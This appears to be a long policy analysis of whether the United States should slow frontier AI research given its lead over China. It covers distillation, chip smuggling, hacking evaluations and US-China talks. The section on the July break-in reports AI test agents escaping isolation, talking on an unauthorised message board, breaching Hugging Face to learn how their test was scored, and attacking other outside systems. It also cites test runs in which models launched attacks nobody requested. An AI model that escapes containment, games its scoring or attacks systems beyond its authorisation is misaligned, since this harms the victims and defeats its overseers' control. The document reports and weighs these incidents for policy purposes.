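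Those who argue that China could manage alone point to its researchers and inventions. Chan describes Chinese work on reducing the memory and computing power that models need. These inventions are real, but Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to innovate faster than those with many, which can test more ideas. China therefore most likely depends partly on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat but still narrow the gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would probably reduce the American lead without eliminating it.

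American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other measures have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering the hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Copiers can still buy access through resellers. When a model writes software, they can also see each step it takes and check whether the program works.

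If these defences succeed, the American lead should grow towards the 13 months that compute alone would give. But Chinese laboratories would then depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less and the lead would shrink faster.

### Theft and the security of laboratories

A thief who took a model's weights would not have to imitate the model. Such a theft could erase the whole lead in models overnight, although the country with more chips could still run more copies and would find it easier to train a successor. Parrack, citing a 2024 RAND report, claims that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need the government's help.

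There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation, partly because victims do not notice successful spying. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. He took technical documents rather than a finished model, but the case shows that one employee can take valuable secrets.

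Poor security weakens the argument for speed, because if China can steal a new American model, it benefits too. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, argues that it must improve security to do so. Parrack thinks that pacing would give laboratories time to improve security, but a cap on research would not make them use that time to hire guards or isolate their servers. A law could require both measures, and would protect the lead even if it raised costs somewhat.

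### Chip sales and smuggling compared with safety rules

Chip exports and safety rules both change the ratio of American to Chinese compute, so their effects can be compared directly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Safety rules that added 2 per cent to the cost of training would reduce the American advantage about as much as letting China obtain another 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of its total. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $1.2 billion.

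Smugglers may have moved more than twice as many chips through Malaysia alone. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of roughly $3 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips. Smuggling would produce such a mismatch, but the mismatch does not prove that smuggling took place.

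The table starts from a nine-to-one American advantage in compute and uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that each doubling of that advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead. The sales volumes are hypothetical, and each Nvidia H200 is counted as one H100.

| Change | New ratio | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 8.8 to 1 | 3 days shorter |
| China gets 100,000 more smuggled chips | 8.6 to 1 | 1 week shorter |
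| Nvidia sells China 500,000 H200s | 7.2 to 1 | 1 month shorter |
| Nvidia sells China 2 million H200s | 4.5 to 1 | 3 months shorter |
| A cap halves American research compute | 4.5 to 1 for research | 3 months shorter |
| China loses all its smuggled chips | 13.5 to 1 | 2 months longer |

These are rough estimates of the lead's eventual size, and they leave out delays such as a wait before release. They still show that disclosure and testing rules have a small effect compared with large chip sales, while a strict cap on research could shrink the lead as much as the largest sale in the table.

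The Institute for Progress's projection for 2026, cited by Astral Codex Ten, implies an even larger effect from smuggling. If smuggling reduced the American advantage to 10:1 from the expected 31:1, the lead would be about five months shorter.

The Commerce Department has loosened some restrictions and tightened others. A January 2026 rule lets officials approve H200 chip sales to China case by case, up to half the volume that American customers buy, while the department's November rule restricts overseas rentals.

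Beijing has limited legal sales more than Washington has. According to Heffernan, Chinese regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and Nvidia's chief executive said in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. Smuggling and overseas rental therefore probably matter more than legal sales now, but H200 sales could grow quickly if Beijing eased its limits.

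Supporters of chip sales say the sales keep China dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Huawei already has enough customers, which weakens this argument. Its production depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, so Chinese companies that bought the H200 would probably use it alongside Huawei's chips rather than instead of them. Anthropic warns that Chinese companies could catch up by 2028 if Washington leaves gaps in its controls, but it competes with those companies and would gain from tighter rules.

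David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". By that standard, selling China half a million H200s would be a much bigger concession than requiring American companies to test their models and publish the results.

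## What a lead is worth to national security, and what haste costs

A lead in frontier AI makes a country safer only if its armed forces and intelligence agencies can make good use of better models before rivals have equally good ones. This is much easier in hacking than in building submarines. The benefit must also outweigh the harm from accidents that hurried development makes more likely.

### From a better model to military power

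| Use | How directly the model matters | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Very directly, since a model can do much of the work itself | Access to the target, avoiding detection, computing power |
| Intelligence analysis | Directly, once the model runs on a secret network | The intercepts, images and files that the agency holds |
| Planning | Less directly | Accurate data on both sides' forces, and commanders who use the advice |
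| Weapons design | Mainly at the design stage | Testing, factories and procurement |
| Faster research | Perhaps enormously, but this is unproven | Laboratories, experiments and time to build what researchers invent |

In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) discuss many of these uses, drawing on interviews with senior national security officials. They wrote the paper for OpenAI, which benefits when governments consider AI vital. Yet their interviewees often named adoption, rather than the technology, as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

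An intelligence agency could use a better model to process more intercepts, and perhaps to work out secrets that nobody has leaked. Pruet and colleagues mention public-key cryptography, a basis of secure communication online, which Britain's GCHQ discovered and kept secret for years before anyone described it in public. A capable enough model might rediscover a secret like that without any spying. In everyday analysis, however, the data matter more than the model. An agency with good intercepts and last year's model would probably learn more about an enemy's plans than one with the newest model and no intercepts.

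A small difference between planning models could have a sudden effect, because some moves look attractive until their consequences appear several decisions later. If one army's system can plan five decisions ahead and its enemy's only four, it can set traps that the enemy's system will fail to detect. But a planner in a real war does not know exactly what forces the enemy has or where they are, and each wrong guess makes the later steps of the plan less reliable.

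Weapons designers gain less, because much of their work happens away from the computer. The cell in Yemen that wrote guidance software with Claude still had to build and fire a rocket, and its test apparently failed. If a missile takes ten years to develop and a better model lets engineers finish the design six months early, the missile arrives at most 5 per cent sooner. Drone software is an exception, since an army can load a new version overnight.

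AI could matter most by speeding up science. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, researchers would have made as much progress as they would have made in a century at the old pace, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. Engineers would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea.

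### Simulated attacks on company networks

Hacking provides the strongest evidence that a better model can quickly become a better weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over without human help. "The Last Ones" is a network of about 20 computers in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an organisation with industrial equipment.

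"Zero Energy", which took five months to build, is much harder. It has separate systems for the company's offices, its administrators and its research, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through them. The model has to obtain the coded form of the password that controls the research computers.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
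| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The early results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Success rates based on only ten runs are rough. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos may be partly luck. The Last Ones also had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

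GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, in results AISI published on 1 December 2026. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win all 12 only about one time in twenty. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by the older model, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

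The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-defended organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic defences but nobody monitoring it. One of Windows' stronger defences was turned off for technical reasons. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, though the models still had no login details.

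AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do better with larger budgets, better tools or a human guide. But they could do worse against real networks with alert defenders.

Another test suggests that detection could still stop them. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 per cent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, with the right tools and access, the model can develop new attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. Both findings can be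 true if many systems that their owners consider well protected fall short of Irregular's standard.

### What a few months buy

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a country six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's models can. If the length doubled every 8 months, as AISI had estimated in November 2025, the tasks would be about 1.7 times as long. Both estimates are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

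A lead is worth more when it includes a sudden jump. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every completed run. For a few months, a state with only the older model might have been unable to carry out attacks that were routine for a state with the newer one.

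An attacker can use such a lead immediately. It could break into many networks and install hidden ways back in that might still be useful after its rival caught up. But each attack risks revealing the method, and the victim can then repair the flaw and look for it elsewhere.

Defenders need longer than attackers because they have to find flaws, write repairs and persuade thousands of organisations to install them. Losing half of a lead hurts fast defenders much more than slow ones. Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers get an equally good one, and use it to repair half of their remaining flaws every two months. About 13 per cent of the flaws are left when the attackers catch up. With a three-month lead, 35 per cent are left. If defenders instead take a year to repair half their flaws, 71 per cent are left after six months and 84 per cent after three.

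Some defenders have started using frontier AI. Two British government pilot schemes used it to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in official systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Defenders may not have long, because open-weight models are catching up at hacking. AISI found that their lag has shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months now. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, expects open models to match Astra at hacking during 2027.

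Haigh's forecast strengthens the Free Beacon's objection that a halt would leave defenders without new models. It also strengthens the case for giving defenders a model before its general release.

### A decisive lead or wide use

People who think a lead in models is decisive tend to expect AI to improve faster than rivals can copy it, especially once AI can do research. Anthropic believes democracies must lead in both developing and using AI, because the leaders will shape the rules for it. The company sells frontier models to democratic governments, so it is also arguing for its own importance.

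Others expect the country that uses good models most widely to gain the advantage, even if its models are not the best. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes China as betting on wide adoption and America as betting that the most capable models will give it an unassailable advantage. Pruet and colleagues point out that inventions with many uses have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, Europeans developed the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude, for commercial navigation, but it also let their navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

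If a lead is decisive, followers should take longer and longer to reproduce the leader's advances, and the country with the best model should be able to do things its rivals cannot stop. If wide use matters more than a lead, older models should cause much of the damage in real conflicts, and armies that adopt AI quickly should do better than those with better models.

Recent cyberattacks fit the second view better. In autumn 2026, the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions all reported attacks that apparently involved AI. Canada found a breach of its export permit system, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but says the attackers exploited old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary hackers could not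 (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or the models they used, so a frontier model may have been involved in some cases.

Drones in Ukraine also suggest that a lead in AI may not be decisive, since much of their autonomy comes from simple software. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, however, is what someone who believes in decisive leads would expect. Whether that lead lasts depends on how soon Chinese developers can match Astra. AISI warned in its summer comparison that the shrinking gap did not show whether open models would also reproduce the recent jumps.

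For now, using AI widely probably matters more in most military work than having a lead of a few months, which matters mainly in hacking. This could change quickly if AI began to do most AI research.

Computing power is valuable on both views. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs against a network like Zero Energy, so a country with more chips could attack or test far more targets with the same model. But most American chips serve private customers. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to switch a country's chips to national purposes in an emergency.

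### The July break-in and other costs of haste

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. ITPro reports that they reached Hugging Face's production database.

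Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Parrack lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. They took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, downloaded American census data with access keys they found online, and entered a private Medicare statistics site in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside systems. Even AISI, a government tester, lost control of its agents when Mythos 5 began an unauthorised attack on real targets during an evaluation.

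OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more work in September after another agent got past its network restrictions. It then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

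If Chinese intelligence had sent 700 AI agents into an American technology company, the US government would have called it a national security incident. The damage to the victim is the same whether or not the attacker intended it. A developer that cannot contain its AI agents, or that takes a week to notice they have escaped, may also struggle to keep out spies. On this view, the break-ins are security failures, and a lead that depends on such haste is worth less than it appears.

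An article in The Conversation goes further and calls an unregulated AI industry a greater threat to the United States than a surge in Chinese ability. Its evidence includes foreign hackers' use of American models, which shows that the danger is real. But it does not estimate the harm from either threat, so it does not establish which is greater. Foreign misuse also supports rules on access more than it supports slower research.

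People who oppose slowing down can reply that these incidents show a need for better security. Engineers can isolate test systems properly, watch agents while they work and stop them when they go wrong. In the NCSC's statement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, similarly called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. A cap on research compute would not have closed the hole OpenAI's agents escaped through, and none of the intrusions is known to have damaged a military system.

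This is a good reply as long as security improves as fast as the models do. In AISI simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The newer model was therefore more capable and also more likely to do unauthorised harm. OpenAI has had to stop some work more than once while it improved its controls, which suggests that security and speed sometimes conflict. But its pauses have been short, so they are better evidence for stopping when controls fail than for a long moratorium.

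### Weighing a six-month delay

Suppose that Congress is considering a six-month halt to frontier research, which would make a grave accident less likely but shorten the American lead. The halt reduces expected harm if

a × A > m × v × L

where a is the reduction in the chance of an accident and A is the harm an accident would do. On the other side, m is the number of months of lead lost, v is the extra chance of a serious defeat for each of those months, and L is the harm from the defeat.

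This starting example uses invented numbers. An accident and a defeat each do 100 units of harm. The halt reduces the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 3 per cent. Chinese developers, who depend partly on American work, slow down half as much as American developers, so the United States loses three months of its lead. Each lost month raises the chance of defeat by half a percentage point.

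| Change to the starting assumptions | Expected accident harm avoided | Expected harm from a shorter lead | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | No halt |
| The chance of an accident falls to 2% instead of 3% | 2.0 | 1.5 | Halt |
| An accident does twice as much harm | 2.0 | 1.5 | Halt |
| Chinese developers do not slow down | 1.0 | 3.0 | No halt |
| Chinese developers slow down as much as American ones | 1.0 | 0 | Halt |
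| Each lost month adds 0.1 points to the chance of defeat | 1.0 | 0.3 | Halt |

Small changes to any of these assumptions reverse the answer, and the evidence about them is uneven. Distillation gives some idea of how much China depends on American work. AISI's tests help show how much a month's lead matters in hacking, but not in war as a whole. The summer's incidents show that accidents happen, but nobody has measured how much a six-month halt would reduce the chance of a grave one. People also disagree about what counts as grave, since accidents could range from an expensive break-in to a permanent loss of control.

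The dispute over decisive leads affects the choice of v, the value of each month. Someone who thinks wide use matters more than a lead will choose a low v, and then even a modest gain in safety justifies the halt. Someone who expects AI research to speed up suddenly will want to avoid losing the months just before it does, which could be worth more than all the others. The formula gives every month the same value, so it would understate the harm of a badly timed halt.

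It also leaves out accidents in China. If a narrower gap made Chinese developers hurry and raised the chance of an accident there by 0.4 percentage points, the halt would avoid 0.6 units of harm instead of 1, assuming that an accident in either country would harm Americans equally.

Better security also changes the calculation. Suppose that properly isolated test systems and constant monitoring cut the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 3 per cent without reducing the lead. If a halt then cut the chance only to 2.5 per cent, it would avoid 0.5 units of harm and cause 1.5. But if developers could not make those security improvements while racing, the halt's benefits would include them. It would then avoid 1.5 units of harm, as much as it caused.

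## Restrictions that depend on what rivals do

A fixed six-month halt continues even if China races ahead. A conditional restriction could end early if a rival came too close, or begin only when research became dangerous. The government would not have to rely on one forecast, but it would need to measure the rival's progress, or the danger, fast enough to act.

### Slowing only as far as the lead allows

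In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

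But he argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, because otherwise Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Under this rule, companies slow down while their lead is long enough and speed up again when it gets too short.

Someone then has to decide how long a lead is enough. Suppose the US government wants to keep a lead of at least three months, and American research runs at two-thirds of its present speed until the lead shrinks to that length. The table uses the range of current estimates of the lead.

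| Estimated lead | Lead that can be spent | Length of slowdown if China keeps its speed | Length if Chinese progress half depends on American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| 9 months | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The slowdown could last three months or three years, depending on which estimates officials believe. A company that wanted to speed up could cite a test on which Chinese models do well, while a safety campaigner could cite one on which they do badly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must be ahead on, by how much and for how long, to lead in AI. Congress could settle some of these arguments in advance by naming the tests and the agency that runs them, perhaps CAISI using its unpublished tests.

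A rival could also manipulate the measurement. If a Chinese laboratory kept four months of progress secret, an apparent American lead of three months would actually be a one-month deficit, unless American companies had better unreleased models too. The laboratory would have a reason to do this if it wanted the Americans to keep going slowly. It could also buy chips and train engineers while it waited for the Americans to speed up again. But if it stayed behind by actually working more slowly, the United States would have gained some mutual restraint without a treaty.

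### Anthropic's interest in the rule

A slowdown that preserves the American lead could also preserve Anthropic's place in the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of the same argument, he adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic has since made a real but modest sacrifice by putting off training its next model by at least six weeks.

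Amodei argues in his November essay that a company has more power to pull competitors towards safer practices when it is ahead, but concedes that it can still do so from behind. The blogger thezvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic could encourage safety from second place, it has less reason to race for first.

Amodei's outside evaluators would check whether companies keep their promises, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, reports that Anthropic chose to admit its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. It also reports a complaint from David Sacks that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

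This is a good reason to have a public body that can impose penalties decide how large the lead is and whether companies are keeping to the limit. It doesn't prove that Amodei is wrong about the danger, and he also asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for every frontier company.

### Preparing now and acting at a threshold

The Institute for Progress would tie a slowdown to danger instead of the lead over rivals. In August 2026, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government define in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. If research crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest work, which they could then use to make automation safer or spread the AI they already have.

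Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations worth making either way. A measure should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious laboratories and countries at a systematic disadvantage, slow the spread of existing AI or create a regulator that a few companies could exploit. Their 23 recommendations include training government experts, developing verification technology, preparing for diplomacy and extending the American lead over China.

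To apply a threshold, officials would need to know how much research AI was doing inside each company. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish this information but advise against a law that would force them to. They would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management, safety incidents and the protection of whistleblowers. A company might therefore publish less as it neared a threshold, when officials would need more information. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap by requiring developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

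The government could also act too late. By the institute's figures, AI's abilities in software development double every seven months. If officials took two months to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold and four more to redirect its work, those abilities would have grown 1.8-fold, so the government would have to set the threshold at about 55 per cent of the dangerous level. If AI sped up research so much that its abilities doubled every two months, they would grow eightfold during the same delay, and the threshold would have to be an eighth of that level. Companies would then complain, with some justification, that the government was slowing down harmless work.

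The two rules can also conflict. If research became dangerous when the American lead was nearly gone, the institute's threshold would call for a slowdown and Amodei's rule would forbid one. Neither rule would give a government a good choice unless China slowed down too.

### A limit shared with China

Amodei's essay sets out four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The third would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. According to the article, the comparison is limited because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

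Each side would have to be able to detect a violation in time to respond. The deal could fail if one side cheated or wrongly believed that the other had. Limiting what goes into research instead might not solve the problem, because developers could game such limits, as Amodei concedes.

China also has less reason to want a limit on the speed of AI development. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers and companies think runaway self-improvement is a long way off, partly because they have too little computing power to attempt it soon. The companies are trying to move faster to catch up. Beijing worries more about the political and social harms that its chatbot rules address. Chan sees limited signs that it is beginning to take larger threats seriously, including AI-assisted hacking.

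A narrow agreement therefore has better prospects than a general slowdown. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A common standard for such refusals would protect both countries without weakening either's competitive position much.

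### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese and American experts have discussed AI and national security unofficially since 2019, in meetings run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. MacCarthy and Schonander say those meetings helped prepare the first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

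After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The US government calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Amodei applauded the incident hotline in a footnote to his essay of 30 November, but did not mention a later meeting there.

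The agreement does not require either country to train smaller models, delay releases, admit inspectors or disclose its military research. It also does not require the United States to relax its chip controls. An American or Chinese company could therefore slow down or speed up without breaking it.

The incident channel could still help if escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack, because a prompt explanation could calm the crisis. But Washington might not find out in time to give one. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so Washington could not have warned anyone during the attack. A government might also prefer not to admit that one of its military systems had escaped.

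The talks could become more useful. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill suggests quarterly meetings led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with working groups that continue between meetings. The groups' subjects would include nuclear command, biological threats, frontier-model safety and incident reports. Bill, who drafted the proposal with OpenAI's Astra model, doubts that politics will allow it. His plan would not limit AI development either, but officials who had already agreed on how to define and measure dangerous abilities could negotiate a limit more quickly.

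### How large an outsider's programme must be

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind Russia, North Korea or anyone else. Whether an outsider could defeat it depends on what the deal is meant to prevent. A group with a downloaded model and two servers might be able to defeat a ban on AI help with biological weapons. An outsider would need far more to defeat a freeze on frontier training, because it would have to have enough chips to reach the frozen level before the freeze ended.

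We can estimate that number from Grok 4, whose training would take 100,000 H100s about five months to match. If training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year since its release in July 2025, the largest models of December 2026 took about seven times as much computation to train.

| Length of the freeze | H100s needed to match Grok 4 | H100s needed to match the frontier of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
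| 1 year | 42,000 | 290,000 |
| 3 years | 14,000 | 97,000 |
| 10 years | 4,200 | 29,000 |

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for all other countries. If China's share is about 2 million H100-equivalents, those other countries have fewer than 700,000 between them. To reach the present frontier within a year, Russia or North Korea would need to use more than two-fifths of that total in a single project.

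With the roughly 10,000 chips it reportedly obtained through Indian companies, Russia would need 29 years to match the frontier of December 2026. But methods also improve, and if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, Russia could wait a little over four years, train for about a year and a half, and match that frontier in less than six years. It might take longer if a freeze at that level also slowed research into better methods.

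A two-year freeze could therefore leave out Russia and North Korea with little risk, but a ten-year freeze could not. Even then, an outsider that reached the frozen level would only have caught up with two countries that had far more chips and could resume training. It would do more damage if it went on to build something dangerous before they noticed.

The two parties could also use outsiders to evade the deal. A Chinese company might move chips to Russia and train a model there, or an American company might do the same in the Gulf. The agreement would have to bind companies wherever they trained models and stop them from supplying large projects in countries outside it. China is well placed to restrain Russia by limiting supply, because most of Russia's imported advanced processors arrive through China and Hong Kong.

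Friendly countries may resent such rules. The New Indian Express notes that everything in Amodei's essay that would slow China would also slow any other country trying to catch up, including India. The Korea Times calls for middle powers, which lack the computing power to build rival frontier models, to pool their resources. If that pool grew large enough, a freeze might have to cover it too.

### Chip controls and security as the price of slowing down

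Some supporters of pacing would use export controls and laboratory security to lengthen the American lead before American companies gave up any of it. In his essay, Amodei asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also calls for action against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. Shultz adds that Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation and stronger security at AI companies.

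Under this trade, stopping China from using any smuggled chips would eventually add about two months to the American lead, by the estimate given two sections earlier. If China did not otherwise change its speed, that gain would roughly offset six months of American research at two-thirds speed. Washington could count on the gain only after it saw the smuggling stop. If American companies slowed down first and the smuggling continued, the slowdown would shrink the lead they already had.

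Controls on chips may also make a mutual deal harder. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual one. This threat works only if the United States will lift the controls once China agrees, so Washington would have to choose between using them to win a deal and using them to protect its lead for good.

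The New Indian Express makes a related objection using the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader sometimes holds back while its rival sprints. In that model, the rival stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The article criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Real governments respond to factors the model leaves out, but the criticism is fair if the aim is to persuade China to slow down as well.

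Laboratory security creates much less of a conflict. China can reasonably object when the United States blocks its purchases, but has no comparable complaint when OpenAI guards its own files. Better security would also make a mutual limit safer, because a country that had stopped training could not secretly catch up by stealing the other's models.

### How China sees the proposals

According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were American policy. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper good governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development that benefits everyone.

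Several Chinese experts see little difference between Amodei and the officials who reject a slowdown. They argue in the state-run Global Times that both camps want to contain China and keep American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicts that no company will really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

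The newspaper chose these experts, and none of them could easily have praised American chip controls in its pages. Their main criticism still has a basis in Amodei's text, where he asks for China's eventual cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. They are less convincing about the slowdown itself, because an American company that holds back its own research takes nothing from a Chinese one and gives it time to catch up.

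Amodei's wording may also do some harm. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Even if Amodei is right about the threat, he would stress what both countries stand to lose.

In October 2023 Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies to hold others back. It also calls for human control, testing according to risk and a larger role for the United Nations. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely base.

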